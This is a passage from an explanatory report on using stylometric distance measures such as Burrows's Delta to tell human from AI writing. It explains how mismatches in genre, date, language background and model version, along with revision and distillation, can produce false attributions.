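| Different authors, different topics | 0.70 |

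Reports by one author on different topics were more alike than reports by different authors on the same topic. Sharing an author added 0.13 to the similarity, while sharing a topic added only 0.02 for reports by different authors. An analyst's reports on the same topic were no more alike than the same analyst's reports on different topics, which suggests that the similarity didn't come from reusing passages from earlier reports.

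For AI attribution, this suggests that a difference in topic matters less than a difference in format or genre. Topic could still mislead the comparison, though. All the reports came from one institution with a strong house style, and a suspicious text may be much further in subject from its reference set than these reports were from each other.

Iakovlev and Littvay also found a case where a clear separation had little to do with authorship. During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump's Twitter account posted from an Android phone, usually his own, and an iPhone that his staff used. When they joined the tweets into groups of 50, Burrows's Delta separated the two phones' tweets almost perfectly. But the iPhone tweets were full of links, hashtags and campaign promotion. On the map of three-letter sequences, removing links and hashtags cut the silhouette from 0.21 to 0.08. Much of the remaining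 iPhone prose used Trump's own turns of phrase.

His speeches show a similar problem. Delta almost perfectly separated speeches he delivered with a teleprompter from those he improvised, and scripted speeches in which he often departed from the text fell nearer to the improvised ones. The scripted speeches were both prepared in advance and worked on by speechwriters, so either difference might explain the separation.

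### Rowling and Galbraith

The best-known modern success of stylometry also shows how an unsuitable reference set can make an answer look too certain. In 2013, the *Sunday Times* investigated whether J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the supposed newcomer Robert Galbraith. Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, compared the book with Rowling's writing and with novels by three British women crime writers. His four tests were not conclusive, but Rowling was the most likely candidate overall, and she admitted writing it.

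Juola did not use Delta, but stylo, a popular software package for stylometry, includes the case as a built-in example, with word frequencies from *The Cuckoo's Calling*, eight novels by Rowling, and others by C. S. Lewis, J. R. R. Tolkien and Harlan Coben. Delta easily groups the Galbraith novel with Rowling's. Orekhov (2024), in *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?*, objects that this test is too easy, because none of the other writers was a plausible candidate to have written a modern British detective novel. Lewis and Tolkien wrote fantasy and died decades before Rowling published her first novel. Coben is a contemporary crime writer, but he is American.

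Orekhov repeated the comparison with two sets of more suitable rivals. One contained six recent detective novels by Tana French, Graeme Macrae Burnet and Stuart Turton. The other contained eight fantasy novels by Freda Warrington, Brandon Sanderson and Jonathan Stroud. He compared each set with the Galbraith novel and the seven Harry Potter books.

| Distance from *The Cuckoo's Calling* | With detective novels | With fantasy novels |
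|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter novels | 0.83 to 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.11 |
| Nearest novel by someone else | 0.89 (Turton) | 1.20 (Stroud) |

Rowling was still the nearest author in both sets. Among the detective novels, though, Turton's *The Devil and the Dark Water* was closer to the Galbraith novel than *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* was. In both sets, the distance between Galbraith and Rowling was in the range Orekhov found for different authors, and he calls the case borderline.

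He also used the imposters method, which repeatedly checks, on random samples of words, whether the questioned text is closer to a candidate's writing than to other people's. Rowling scored the maximum of 1.00 against both sets. None of the fantasy writers scored above 0.05, but Macrae Burnet scored 0.69, which is high for someone who had nothing to do with the book.

Orekhov attributes the less certain result among detective novels to the many elements that books in this formulaic genre share, but there may be a simpler reason. Every rival in that comparison shared the questioned novel's genre, while Rowling's own books were all fantasy, which put the true author at a disadvantage. Among the fantasy writers, all the candidates had the same disadvantage, and her lead was clearer. Her narrow win over the detective writers is therefore better evidence of authorship than her easy win in stylo's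 example.

The distances also depended on the background texts. *The Cuckoo's Calling* and *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* were 0.86 apart in the detective collection and 1.06 apart in the fantasy collection. An investigator therefore can't reuse a cutoff such as 0.9 from one collection in another.

The problem in stylo's example arises in AI attribution when only the AI set contains texts of the same genre as the questioned text. The questioned text is then almost guaranteed to match that set.

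### Formal and second-language prose

Academics regularly write in a genre that resembles AI prose. They learn to avoid contractions and personal anecdotes, pack information into nouns, and use standard phrases to introduce and qualify claims. Karnaukh argues in *Your Text Looks Like from GPT* that training, editing and peer review all make academic prose more uniform, and that language models learned the same conventions from published papers. On this view, the resemblance comes from how academics write, so a better detector would not remove it entirely.

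Karnaukh's evidence consists of online accounts by academics who say others mistook their writing for AI. These accounts describe what such suspicions are like, but they cannot establish how common the suspicions are, because people who have had this experience are more likely to post about it and it is hard to confirm that they used no AI.

Of the features that Dentella and colleagues found, nominalisations and dense noun phrases should make academic prose look more like ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT used fewer passives than the human writers did, and scientific papers traditionally use many, which should make them look less like ChatGPT's writing. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the discipline and the journal, so an investigator needs to measure both in human papers from the same field.

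Writing in a second language can add to the problem. *Who Writes What* (2025) raises the concern that detectors may wrongly flag less proficient writers because their errors and unidiomatic phrases differ from native writing, while advanced learners may produce polished text that resembles a large model's. A writer whose first language has no articles, such as Russian or Chinese, may also use "the" less often than a native speaker would. Dentella and colleagues found fewer function words in ChatGPT's texts than in human texts, so using fewer articles could make a human profile look more like the AI one even if the writer used no AI.

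Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, studied the academic manuscripts of one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. They looked for five signs of predictable writing, including formulaic phrases, consistent formality and a narrow vocabulary. One simulated detector, based on how common these signs were, flagged 62 per cent of the manuscripts. Another, which required at least three signs to occur together, flagged 38 per cent.

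The researchers chose an author with a history of being flagged and built the detectors themselves, so these percentages don't estimate how often second-language writers in general are at risk. One of their signs of AI writing, a narrow vocabulary, may even be evidence against it. Shan and colleagues found that AI texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, by about two standard deviations. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that commercial detectors' false-positive rates vary widely but are worst for students who learned English later.

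Native speakers' essays are an unreliable human reference for an academic paper by a second-language writer. They differ from the paper in both genre and language background, and either difference could make the paper look closer to the AI set.

### Which remedies help

The most effective remedy is to match the genre, which *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* recommends for Delta in general. The investigator should collect human and AI examples of the same kind of writing as the questioned text. A broad label such as "report" may not be enough, since one analyst's short and long reports formed separate clusters. Length, template, intended readers and the writer's command of English can all matter.

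When suitable human examples are scarce, an investigator has to choose between a few well-matched human texts and many poorly matched ones. In the invented example, a few well-matched texts would be better, because adding more human stories would make the human profile more precise but leave the verdict just as wrong. But with very few texts, one person's habits may dominate the human profile.

When the questioned text falls between genres, the investigator can include several genres in the same proportions in both reference sets and use the nearest-neighbour rule instead of pooled profiles. The nearest texts will then usually be of a similar genre, and differences in authorship can determine which of them are closest.

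Removing pronouns does not necessarily remove the effect of genre. In the invented example, dropping "I" changes the human report's distance to 0.50 from the AI essays and 2.63 from the human stories, so the report still looks like AI writing. Dentella and colleagues used 27 words that did not include "I", "he", "she" or "we", and those words still separated the human genres. The remaining words also vary with genre, because a text with more nouns needs more articles and prepositions.

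**Removing words found in only a few texts**, as Hoover did, gets rid of characters' names and specialised terms but leaves the genre difference in place, because "the" and "of" occur in nearly every text and so stay on the list. Removing links, hashtags and standard passages is more useful when the difference is in the format, as with the tweets.

Features that distinguish AI from human writing in every genre would be better, and function words are a reasonable start. Wang describes a test on nineteenth-century prose in which a list of very common words worked better than sequences of three words or three grammatical categories when the training and test texts came from different genres. The list could still depend on genre.

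Shan and colleagues searched for stable features in Wikipedia articles, how-to articles, research abstracts, Reddit answers and stories. They trained one classifier for each kind of text, one for each of eight models, and one for all the text together. Vocabulary variety was among the five most useful features in 13 of the 14 classifiers, and entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use of different words, was among them in 12. Most of their other features depended heavily on the kind of text or the model.

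The classifier for all five kinds of text was more than 90 per cent accurate, so one rule could cover several genres. But its training texts included examples of each genre. A feature can be useful in every genre and still need a different cutoff in each, since a level of variety that is normal in a research abstract may be unusual in a how-to article. To find the cutoff for a genre missing from the training texts, an investigator would need human and AI examples from that genre.

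## How does a difference in date mislead the comparison?

Even within one genre, the human and AI reference texts often come from different years, because texts from before ChatGPT are the easiest to trust as human-written. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes developers of trained detectors pairing such texts with a model's rewrites of them.

When two sets of text come from different years, some of the difference between them may be due to the time gap. Human language changes over time even without AI, and models change their style from one version to the next. Human writing has also changed since people began writing with models and reading their output.

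### Human language before AI

Pronin and Kazartsev plotted their Russian corpus, from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first, and works from the same period tended to cluster with Burrows's, Euclidean and Cosine Delta alike. They had reduced every word to its dictionary form, so changes in Russian word endings don't explain the pattern. But they judged the clustering by eye and did not measure how much of the distance between two works comes from period and how much from authorship.

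Wang reports measurements over shorter spans. A program compared novels by six nineteenth-century French writers and estimated the probability that two novels shared an author. For pairs that did, the estimate averaged 0.949 when the novels appeared within a year of each other and 0.811 when they appeared fifteen years apart. In a collection of German reviews, the score for recognising two texts by one person fell from 0.90 for texts up to a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. Writers' styles also change in different ways. A model that could date texts by certain American authors to within about five years did much worse on other authors, except close contemporaries of the first group, so an investigator can't apply a standard correction for age.

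The writing of a whole field also changes over time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The passive voice fell from 179 uses per 10,000 words in 1982 to 108 in 2023, and self-references such as "we" and "our" rose from 84 to 176. ChatGPT can't have caused any of this, because the first CHI papers that authors could have written with it appeared in 2024.

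Kosch and colleagues also calculated Burrows's Delta between years, using the function words in 29 randomly chosen papers per year. Up to 2020, neighbouring years were typically 0.87 apart, though much of that is probably noise from using so few papers. Before AI tools arrived, the largest ten-year distance was 1.12, from 1982 to 1992. The distance from 2016 to 2026 was 1.37, the largest of any decade.

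Digitisation can also make old texts differ from new ones. The CHI papers from 1982 to 1990 contained no em dashes, and the rate in the following years depended on the volume and how it was scanned. A standard copyright notice appeared in 20 of 25 papers sampled from 2020 but in only 6 per cent of those from 2019, and it distorted Kosch and colleagues' measure of how many phrases papers shared until they removed it. An investigator who counts letter sequences or punctuation could easily mistake these differences for differences in style.

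### Why old human texts make new ones look like AI

Suppose that people's use of "of" and "which" has changed since the 1990s, and that models use these words roughly as recent writers do because they learn largely from recent text. Suppose also that people still use "not" more than models do. The table gives invented frequencies per 100 words for a questioned text that a person wrote in 2022.

| Word | 1990s human texts | 2022 human texts | 2026 AI texts | Questioned text | Standard deviation |
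|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| which | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| not | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Delta to the questioned text | 1.17 | 0.18 | 0.58 | | |

If the investigator's only human texts are those from the 1990s, the questioned text is twice as far from the human set as from the AI set, and the investigator wrongly attributes it to AI. The rate of "not" correctly points to a person, but the rates of "of" and "which" outweigh it. With human texts from 2022, the verdict is correct by a wide margin.

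Ren and colleagues measured this effect by imagining that language models had spread in 2010 instead of 2022. They trained a detector on human scientific abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on single sentences from later abstracts. It wrongly labelled 14.1 per cent of human sentences from 2010 as AI, and 26.6 per cent of those from 2020. A simpler method uses the frequencies of words and short phrases to estimate what share of a collection is AI-written. The true share was practically zero in both years, but this method estimated 2.3 per cent for human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1 per cent for those from 2020.

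These rates don't apply to Delta, because neither method is a plain distance measure and single sentences are very short. But both methods made errors because their human examples were out of date, and a distance measure depends just as much on its human examples.

### How models change between versions

Rudnicka and Juzek found that the split between earlier and later models outweighed the differences between companies, and it shows in ordinary words. The earlier models more often used "and", "to", "can" and abstract nouns such as "information". The later ones more often used "because", "is", "not", "but" and "they", which suits a more direct and argumentative style.

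When they ran Mistral 7B, one of the earlier models, again in 2026, its output was close to the essays it had written for the 2024 corpus. The model versions in a reference set therefore seem to matter much more than the date the text was generated.

Contractions changed especially unevenly:

| Company | Earlier model | Contractions per million words | Later model | Contractions per million words |
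|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku (2024) | 2,550 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30,612 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1,085 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,236 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used only 120. Contractions of "not", such as "don't", rose from an average of 97 per million words in the earlier models to 3,139 in the later ones. Most of that increase came from Claude Haiku 4.5, but without it the later models still averaged 857.

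A reference set built only from GPT-3.5 would therefore make the near-absence of contractions look like a mark of AI. An essay by Claude Haiku 4.5 would look more human on this feature, while a person's formal report with few contractions would look like AI, even though some later models use contractions more often. These counts come from essays on one topic, health misinformation. The comparison included no human texts, so it doesn't show whether the later models write more like people overall.

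Well-known "AI words" go out of date in the same way. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in scientific abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as typical of ChatGPT. In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues tested a published list of 17 AI-associated words and found that 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at double their earlier rate in 2026.

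*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) suggests that "delve" declined both because models were updated and because people became aware of how AI writes. We can't tell from the decline alone which mattered more, since authors may delete the word from text that a model still writes in the old way. Either way, a list of AI words from 2024 would miss much of the AI-assisted writing of 2026.

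Trained detectors also have trouble with new models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram labelled only 34 per cent of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's developers had reported at the time that it caught 99.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues could not explain the gap, though differences in text length and prompts may have contributed. Pangram's results improved considerably after an update in May.

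However, newer models are not always harder to recognise. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that detectors built for earlier models often struggle with later ones, but also finds that a detector trained on one GPT model can work well on others with a similar style. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector was better at recognising newer models, and another showed no clear trend. This is probably because the training texts included few from the small, old models in the test. The most important factor is probably whether the reference set includes text from models similar to the one that produced the questioned text, and release date is only a rough guide to that.

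### Human writing since ChatGPT

Many texts published under people's names since 2022 are partly the work of language models. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* reports an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, about 200,000 papers, had been processed with a language model. They based this on words that had suddenly become more common than expected. The figure is a minimum, presumably because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of those words. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22 per cent of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024.

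Removing papers that declare AI use would not solve the problem. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) examined papers on medRxiv, a website for medical research that has not yet been peer reviewed. In 2025, 20.3 per cent had an em dash in the discussion section, but only 3.6 per cent declared using generative AI to prepare the manuscript. Both figures had been almost flat before 2022. Some of these authors would have used an em dash without AI, but the odds of finding one in a discussion section roughly tripled after ChatGPT's release, so undeclared use is probably much more common than declared use.

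Part of the change comes from existing writers changing how they write. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) analysed 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices. Of the 262 offices that published at least ten releases in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2025, 75.6 per cent used the em dash more often in the later period. Offices replace their staff, so this is weaker evidence than following individual writers would be. The overall rate stayed flat through 2024 and rose only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

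People may also pick up AI-favoured words and use them unaided. The best evidence comes from unscripted speech, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's answer. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most of the AI-associated words it tracked had become moderately more common in unscripted spoken English. Many were already rising before 2022, so models may have amplified an existing trend. Proving that AI caused the change would require following the same speakers for years and recording how much AI text they read. However, Kosch and colleagues describe a study by Yakura and colleagues that linked a rise in such words in academic podcasts to ChatGPT's release, using a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it.

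The spread of a few fashionable words hardly affects attribution by common words. Even at its 2026 rate in CHI papers, "underscore" would appear in only about one in sixteen 500-word texts, and it is far too rare to be among the 100 most frequent words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* counts slightly over a thousand affected words among tens of millions of distinct ones, and finds that the effect is strongest in computer science and practically absent in mathematics. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes an analysis of 18,989 abstracts that found a similar contrast between computational linguistics and mathematics, but the analysis's author founded HumanizeMy.ai and has a commercial interest in the subject.

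The common words have also shifted, at least at CHI. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell papers from 2021–2023 apart from papers from 2024–2026 using only 157 function words. A randomly chosen later paper scored higher than a randomly chosen earlier one 86 per cent of the time. When they split 2011–2016 in the middle as a check, the figure was only 58 per cent. The later papers used "across", "while" and "beyond" more, and "of", "a", "is" and "were" less. The fall in "of" fits a tendency to string nouns together, as when "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation".

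AI probably explains only part of this change. Words in CHI papers began to get longer around 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used ChatGPT. The conference grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, and many of its newer papers are about AI. Kosch and colleagues did not follow individual authors, so newcomers with different habits could explain some of the change. Wang cites a German collection covering 2004 to 2025 that showed no measurable change in the AI era, so the shift is not universal.

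### Clean but dated, or current but mixed

An investigator therefore has to choose between human texts from before late 2022, which are free of AI writing but increasingly out of date, and later texts, which are current but may contain AI writing. Older texts cause false accusations because they make modern human writing look like AI. If the later texts contain AI writing, they make other AI writing look human, so it goes undetected.

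Suppose 13.5 per cent of the human set is AI text that looks just like the text in the AI set. If the investigator pools the texts in each set, the human profile moves 13.5 per cent of the way towards the AI profile. If the investigator uses the nearest-neighbour rule with sets of equal size, about 12 per cent of the AI texts are labelled "human", so an AI-written questioned text would get the wrong label equally often. A vote among the five nearest texts would reduce that to about 1.4 per cent, because at least three of the five would have to be mislabelled.

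The real effect is probably smaller, because many people use models to edit their own text rather than write it from scratch. Wang notes that AI editing and AI generation shift a text's entropy in opposite directions, so edited papers in the human set may not resemble the AI set at all.

If false accusations do more harm than missed cases, a recent set of human writing with a little AI text mixed in may be better than a clean set that is ten years old. The choice is harder when the clean texts are only three or four years old, because for most kinds of writing nobody has measured how much false-positive rates rise over so short a gap.

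Commissioning new human texts avoids the choice between texts that are current and texts that are free of AI writing, but it is expensive and requires making sure the writers don't use AI. Ren and colleagues add that people write differently when they are paid. Teachers can get current texts free of AI writing by having students write under supervision, although a timed classroom exercise differs from an essay written at home.

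Ren and colleagues also trained a detector without any labelled human texts, using known AI texts and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI texts from the same year as the ones it had to classify. It recognised 90.2 per cent of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8 per cent from 2020, so its accuracy on human writing hardly changed with time. It was less good at catching AI text. The method also needs a large batch of texts from the right year, which someone with a single suspicious essay may not have.

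The choice of method can greatly change estimates of how common AI writing is. When Ren and colleagues trained ordinary detectors on human texts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the estimated increase in AI use was more than three times as large as with the method that learns from unlabelled texts. Nobody knows the true figure, but the earlier simulation suggests that the smaller estimate is closer to it.

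### The Italian learner study

*The Influence of AI Tools on University Students' Writing Style* (Bilianos and Florou, 2025) compares stories that Greek university students wrote in Italian, a foreign language they were learning. In 2023, 31 students wrote stories, and their teachers encouraged them to use ChatGPT. In 2024, seven students wrote stories at the university, under supervision and without AI.

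Year and AI use coincided completely in this design. If the stories had split neatly by year, the cause could have been ChatGPT, the year, the supervision or the different students. The stories also differed in length, averaging about 1,000 words in 2023 and about 600 in 2024.

Bilianos and Florou had a program sort the stories into two clusters based on 1,000 words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that were common in one story and rare in the others. The clusters matched neither year nor AI use. Both contained stories from both years, although one had a higher proportion from 2023.

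This is weak evidence that ChatGPT left the students' style unchanged. Seven stories is a small sample, and nobody recorded whether a student in 2023 had asked ChatGPT for a whole draft or for a few corrections. The word weighting also favours subject-specific words, so the program may have sorted the stories by topic. Bilianos and Florou acknowledge that they did not check the stories' topics.

Adding a group of students who wrote without AI in 2023 and a group who wrote with it in 2024 would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the year. Supervising all the students would have removed another difference between the groups.

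### Four groups that separate authorship from date

For AI attribution in general, the four groups are older human texts, newer human texts, older models' texts and newer models' texts. If all four match in genre, topic and length, each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Older human and newer human texts | Change in human writing, including any influence of AI |
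| Older models' and newer models' texts | Change in model style |
| Older human and older models' texts | Authorship, as it showed in the older models |
| Newer human and newer models' texts | Authorship, as it shows in the newer models |
| Older human and newer models' texts | Nothing on its own, because authorship and date both differ |
| Newer human and older models' texts | Nothing on its own, because authorship and date both differ |

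The Italian study made the last of these comparisons, with AI-assisted texts in place of AI-written ones. People who set human texts from before ChatGPT against current models make the one above it. That comparison mixes two differences, which the newer human texts would separate:

(older human − newer model) = (older human − newer human) + (newer human − newer model)

In the invented example, "of" occurs 4.0 times per 100 words in the 1990s human texts and 3.0 times in the 2026 AI texts. Of that gap of 1.0, change in human writing accounts for 0.8 and authorship for only 0.2. For "not", the gap is 0.30, of which 0.05 comes from change over time and 0.25 from authorship. Over all three words, the Delta between the 1990s human texts and the AI texts is 1.75, made up of 1.12 from the date and 0.63 from authorship. (Deltas don't usually add up like this. They do here because each word's frequency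 falls at both steps.)

An investigator can also use the groups to choose words. A word that distinguishes human from AI texts in both same-date comparisons is more likely to be a lasting mark of AI than one that distinguishes them only among the older texts. The older groups should come from just before and just after ChatGPT's release, because there are no AI texts of the same age to compare with human texts from the 1990s.

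Newer human texts are the hardest to collect, and it helps to separate supervised writing from recently published writing. Supervised writing shows how people now write unaided, including any habits they have picked up from AI. Recently published writing may also include AI-generated text. If the genre and writers are similar, the difference between the two gives a rough idea of how much AI text the published writing contains.

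If no newer human texts are available, the other three groups still show how people and models differed around 2022 and 2023, and how models have changed since. They don't show how human writing has changed in the meantime. An investigator could estimate that change by assuming that human writing kept drifting at its earlier pace, but the CHI papers give reason to doubt this assumption. Kosch and colleagues compared 14 measures of style, and 12 of them changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than over any earlier step of the same length.

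## What else can a close match to AI writing mean?

Even if the reference sets match the questioned text in genre, length and date, and the text is closer in style to the AI set, a person may have written it, with or without a model's help. If a model did write it, the match may identify the wrong model.

### When the true author is missing

Attribution is closed-set when the true author is certain to be among the candidates, and open-set when the author may be missing. *More than Word Frequencies* (2012) defines the open-set task as naming the true author if that person is on the list and rejecting every candidate otherwise. Mosteller and Wallace treated the disputed *Federalist* papers as a closed-set problem. *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016) deals with an open-set problem, the authorship of an anonymous Spanish novel for which scholars are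 still proposing new authors.

Good results on closed-set attribution, where the true author is always among the candidates, can be misleading about open-set problems, where the author may not be. In *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019) found that a simple classifier was nearly perfect on Victorian texts in the closed-set case. They concluded that open-set attribution with many candidates needs more robust methods.

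Deciding between "human" and "AI" is an open-set problem even though every author is one or the other, because the reference sets contain only some people and some models. Suppose the texts in each set usually lie at a distance of 0.6 to 0.9 from their nearest neighbour in the same set, and the questioned text is 1.3 from the nearest AI text and 1.4 from the nearest human one. The nearest-neighbour rule labels it "AI", although it resembles nothing in either set. To answer "neither", the investigator needs a distance cutoff based on texts of known origin.

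The text may come from a model missing from the AI set, such as one released after the set was built. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system called ATLAS to recognise five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) using only the oldest of four versions of each. It named the right family for 99.7 per cent of texts by those versions, but only 84.3 per cent of texts by the three later versions. When the kind of text also differed from the training texts, accuracy fell to 74.3 per cent. Guessing would score 20 per cent, so much of a family's style survives from one version to the next, but attributions based on an old set will still be wrong for many new texts.

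Ko and colleagues also tried a version of ATLAS that could reject all its candidates, which were GPT, Claude and Gemini. ATLAS adapts a copy of a small language model to each model family's writing, then checks which copy best predicts the questioned text. This version rejected all three candidates if no adapted copy predicted the text better than the original model did. It rejected all three for 68 per cent of texts by Falcon3 and 75 per cent of texts by Granite 3.0, two models from other developers, but assigned the rest to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

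When several texts share an unknown author, *More than Word Frequencies* suggests attributing each one separately. If the true author is among the candidates, most of the texts should be attributed to that candidate. If not, the attributions should be spread across several candidates. A teacher could try this on a folder of a student's essays. The check fails if the true author is not a candidate but consistently resembles one, as some language models resemble others.

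### When a model revises a person's text

A person may write a draft and ask a model to improve it. *Voice Under Revision* measured how this affects style, using 300 personal stories that averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised every story under three prompts, which asked for an improvement that preserved the story's meaning, an improvement that preserved the author's voice, or just a rewrite.

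The study tracked 13 markers of style. With the plain request to improve the story, all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. These are some of the average changes:

| Marker | Change after revision |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words, as a share of all words | −8% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
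| Dashes | +326% |

The size of the change depended on the model, averaging 0.60 standard deviations across the 13 markers for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking a model only to "rewrite" made little difference. Asking it to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third, but the vocabulary still became 35 per cent more varied.

Claude's rewrites were also more like one another than the originals were on 78 per cent of 58 features of style, Gemini's on 74 per cent and GPT-5.4's on 60 per cent.

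The study tested whether the original writers' styles survived by checking whether each rewrite was closer to its own source than to any of the other 299 originals. A random guess would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The study first used measures of letter sequences and average word length, then repeated the test with Burrows's Delta.

| Model | Matched to source by letter sequences | Matched to source by Burrows's Delta |
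|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Even for GPT-5.4, the model that preserved most of the original style, the comparison traced fewer than 15 per cent of the rewrites to their sources. The writers' habits may still have survived, because if a model shifts every story in the same direction, a rewrite can land nearer to someone else's original even when the stories keep their positions relative to one another. Subtracting the average shift before matching might recover some of the sources. The study also included no stories revised by human editors, whose changes might have made the originals hard to trace too.

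The study did not compare the rewrites with stories that models had written from scratch, so it can't show how often a style-distance test would label them "AI". But many would probably move towards the AI set, because the rewrites had fewer function words and a more varied vocabulary, the same differences that Dentella and colleagues and Shan and colleagues found between AI and human texts.

Other kinds of editing may leave less of a trace. Shan and colleagues found no consistent footprint for AI editors on their 14 measures of style, although certain words were much more common in the edited texts than in human writing. "Notably" was 27 times as common, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" six times. None of the 14 measures counts these words, and Delta would usually miss them too. The two studies used different prompts and texts, and informal stories give a model more to change.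 In *Voice Under Revision*, the drop in contractions, measured in standard deviations, was about ten times as large for transcribed speech as for written recollections. A formal report lightly edited by a model could therefore remain closer to human writing than to AI writing.

### When one model writes like another

Developers sometimes train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. This is called distillation, and the student can pick up the teacher's style. Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS texts by six students whose teachers were known to be GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It attributed between 63 and 94 per cent of each student's texts to the teacher's family. One of the two GPT students started from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model, yet ATLAS attributed most of the texts by each to GPT.

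Ko and colleagues then tested models whose makers have not reported any distillation. ATLAS attributed 94 per cent of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo texts and 85 per cent of Kimi K2.6 texts to Claude, and 91 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro texts to GPT. But ATLAS could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, which weakens these figures as evidence of distillation. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the company behind a text without giving it a list. It attributed 77 per cent of the Kimi K2.6 texts to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, but mistook nearly all texts by the newer Kimi K3 for Claude's.

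A student model also keeps some of its own writing habits. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell a student's texts from its teacher's by features such as vocabulary and grammatical patterns. The classifiers were right 99 per cent of the time for a pair of Mistral models, but only 69 per cent for a Llama pair and 68 per cent for a Gemma pair, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the Llama and Gemma pairs, a single text is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote it.

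Models may also converge without distillation, because their developers train them on similar data. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to the same open-ended questions and found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent. It suggests shared data or contamination by AI-generated text as possible causes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared these figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Sensible answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and register, which explains much of the similarity. The re-evaluation concludes that the convergence is real but smaller than it appeared. Both studies measured similarity with embeddings, so they provide little evidence about the common words that Delta counts.

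A model's style can change during a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had one model write the first four replies in a dialogue and another write the rest. A classifier recognised DeepSeek's replies as not Claude's 97 per cent of the time when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72 per cent of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet. The effect was much smaller when the first model was GPT-6.1 Sol. Copied phrases did not explain this shift. When Tian had the earlier replies reworded in a third model's style, the later ones shifted towards that model. A text started with one chatbot and finished with another could therefore produce a misleading match.

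For these reasons, a match to Claude's texts means at most that Claude, or a model that writes like Claude, produced the text. If the investigator only wants to know whether the writer was human, the resemblance between models is useful, because text from a model missing from the AI set may still resemble text from a model in it.

### What "AI-written" means for a mixed text

If a person wrote a story and Gemini rewrote it, whether the result is AI-written depends on the definition. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, collected three definitions from earlier work:

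- Crothers and colleagues (2023) include any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine".
- Kumarage and colleagues (2024) include whatever comes out of a text-generation system built on a neural language model.
- Wu and colleagues (2025) include cohesive, grammatical and relevant content that a large language model generates.

Under the Crothers definition, a human essay counts as AI-written if a program corrects a single comma. The Kumarage definition covers a model's translation or paraphrase of a person's work. The Wu definition, taken literally, excludes a model's incoherent output.

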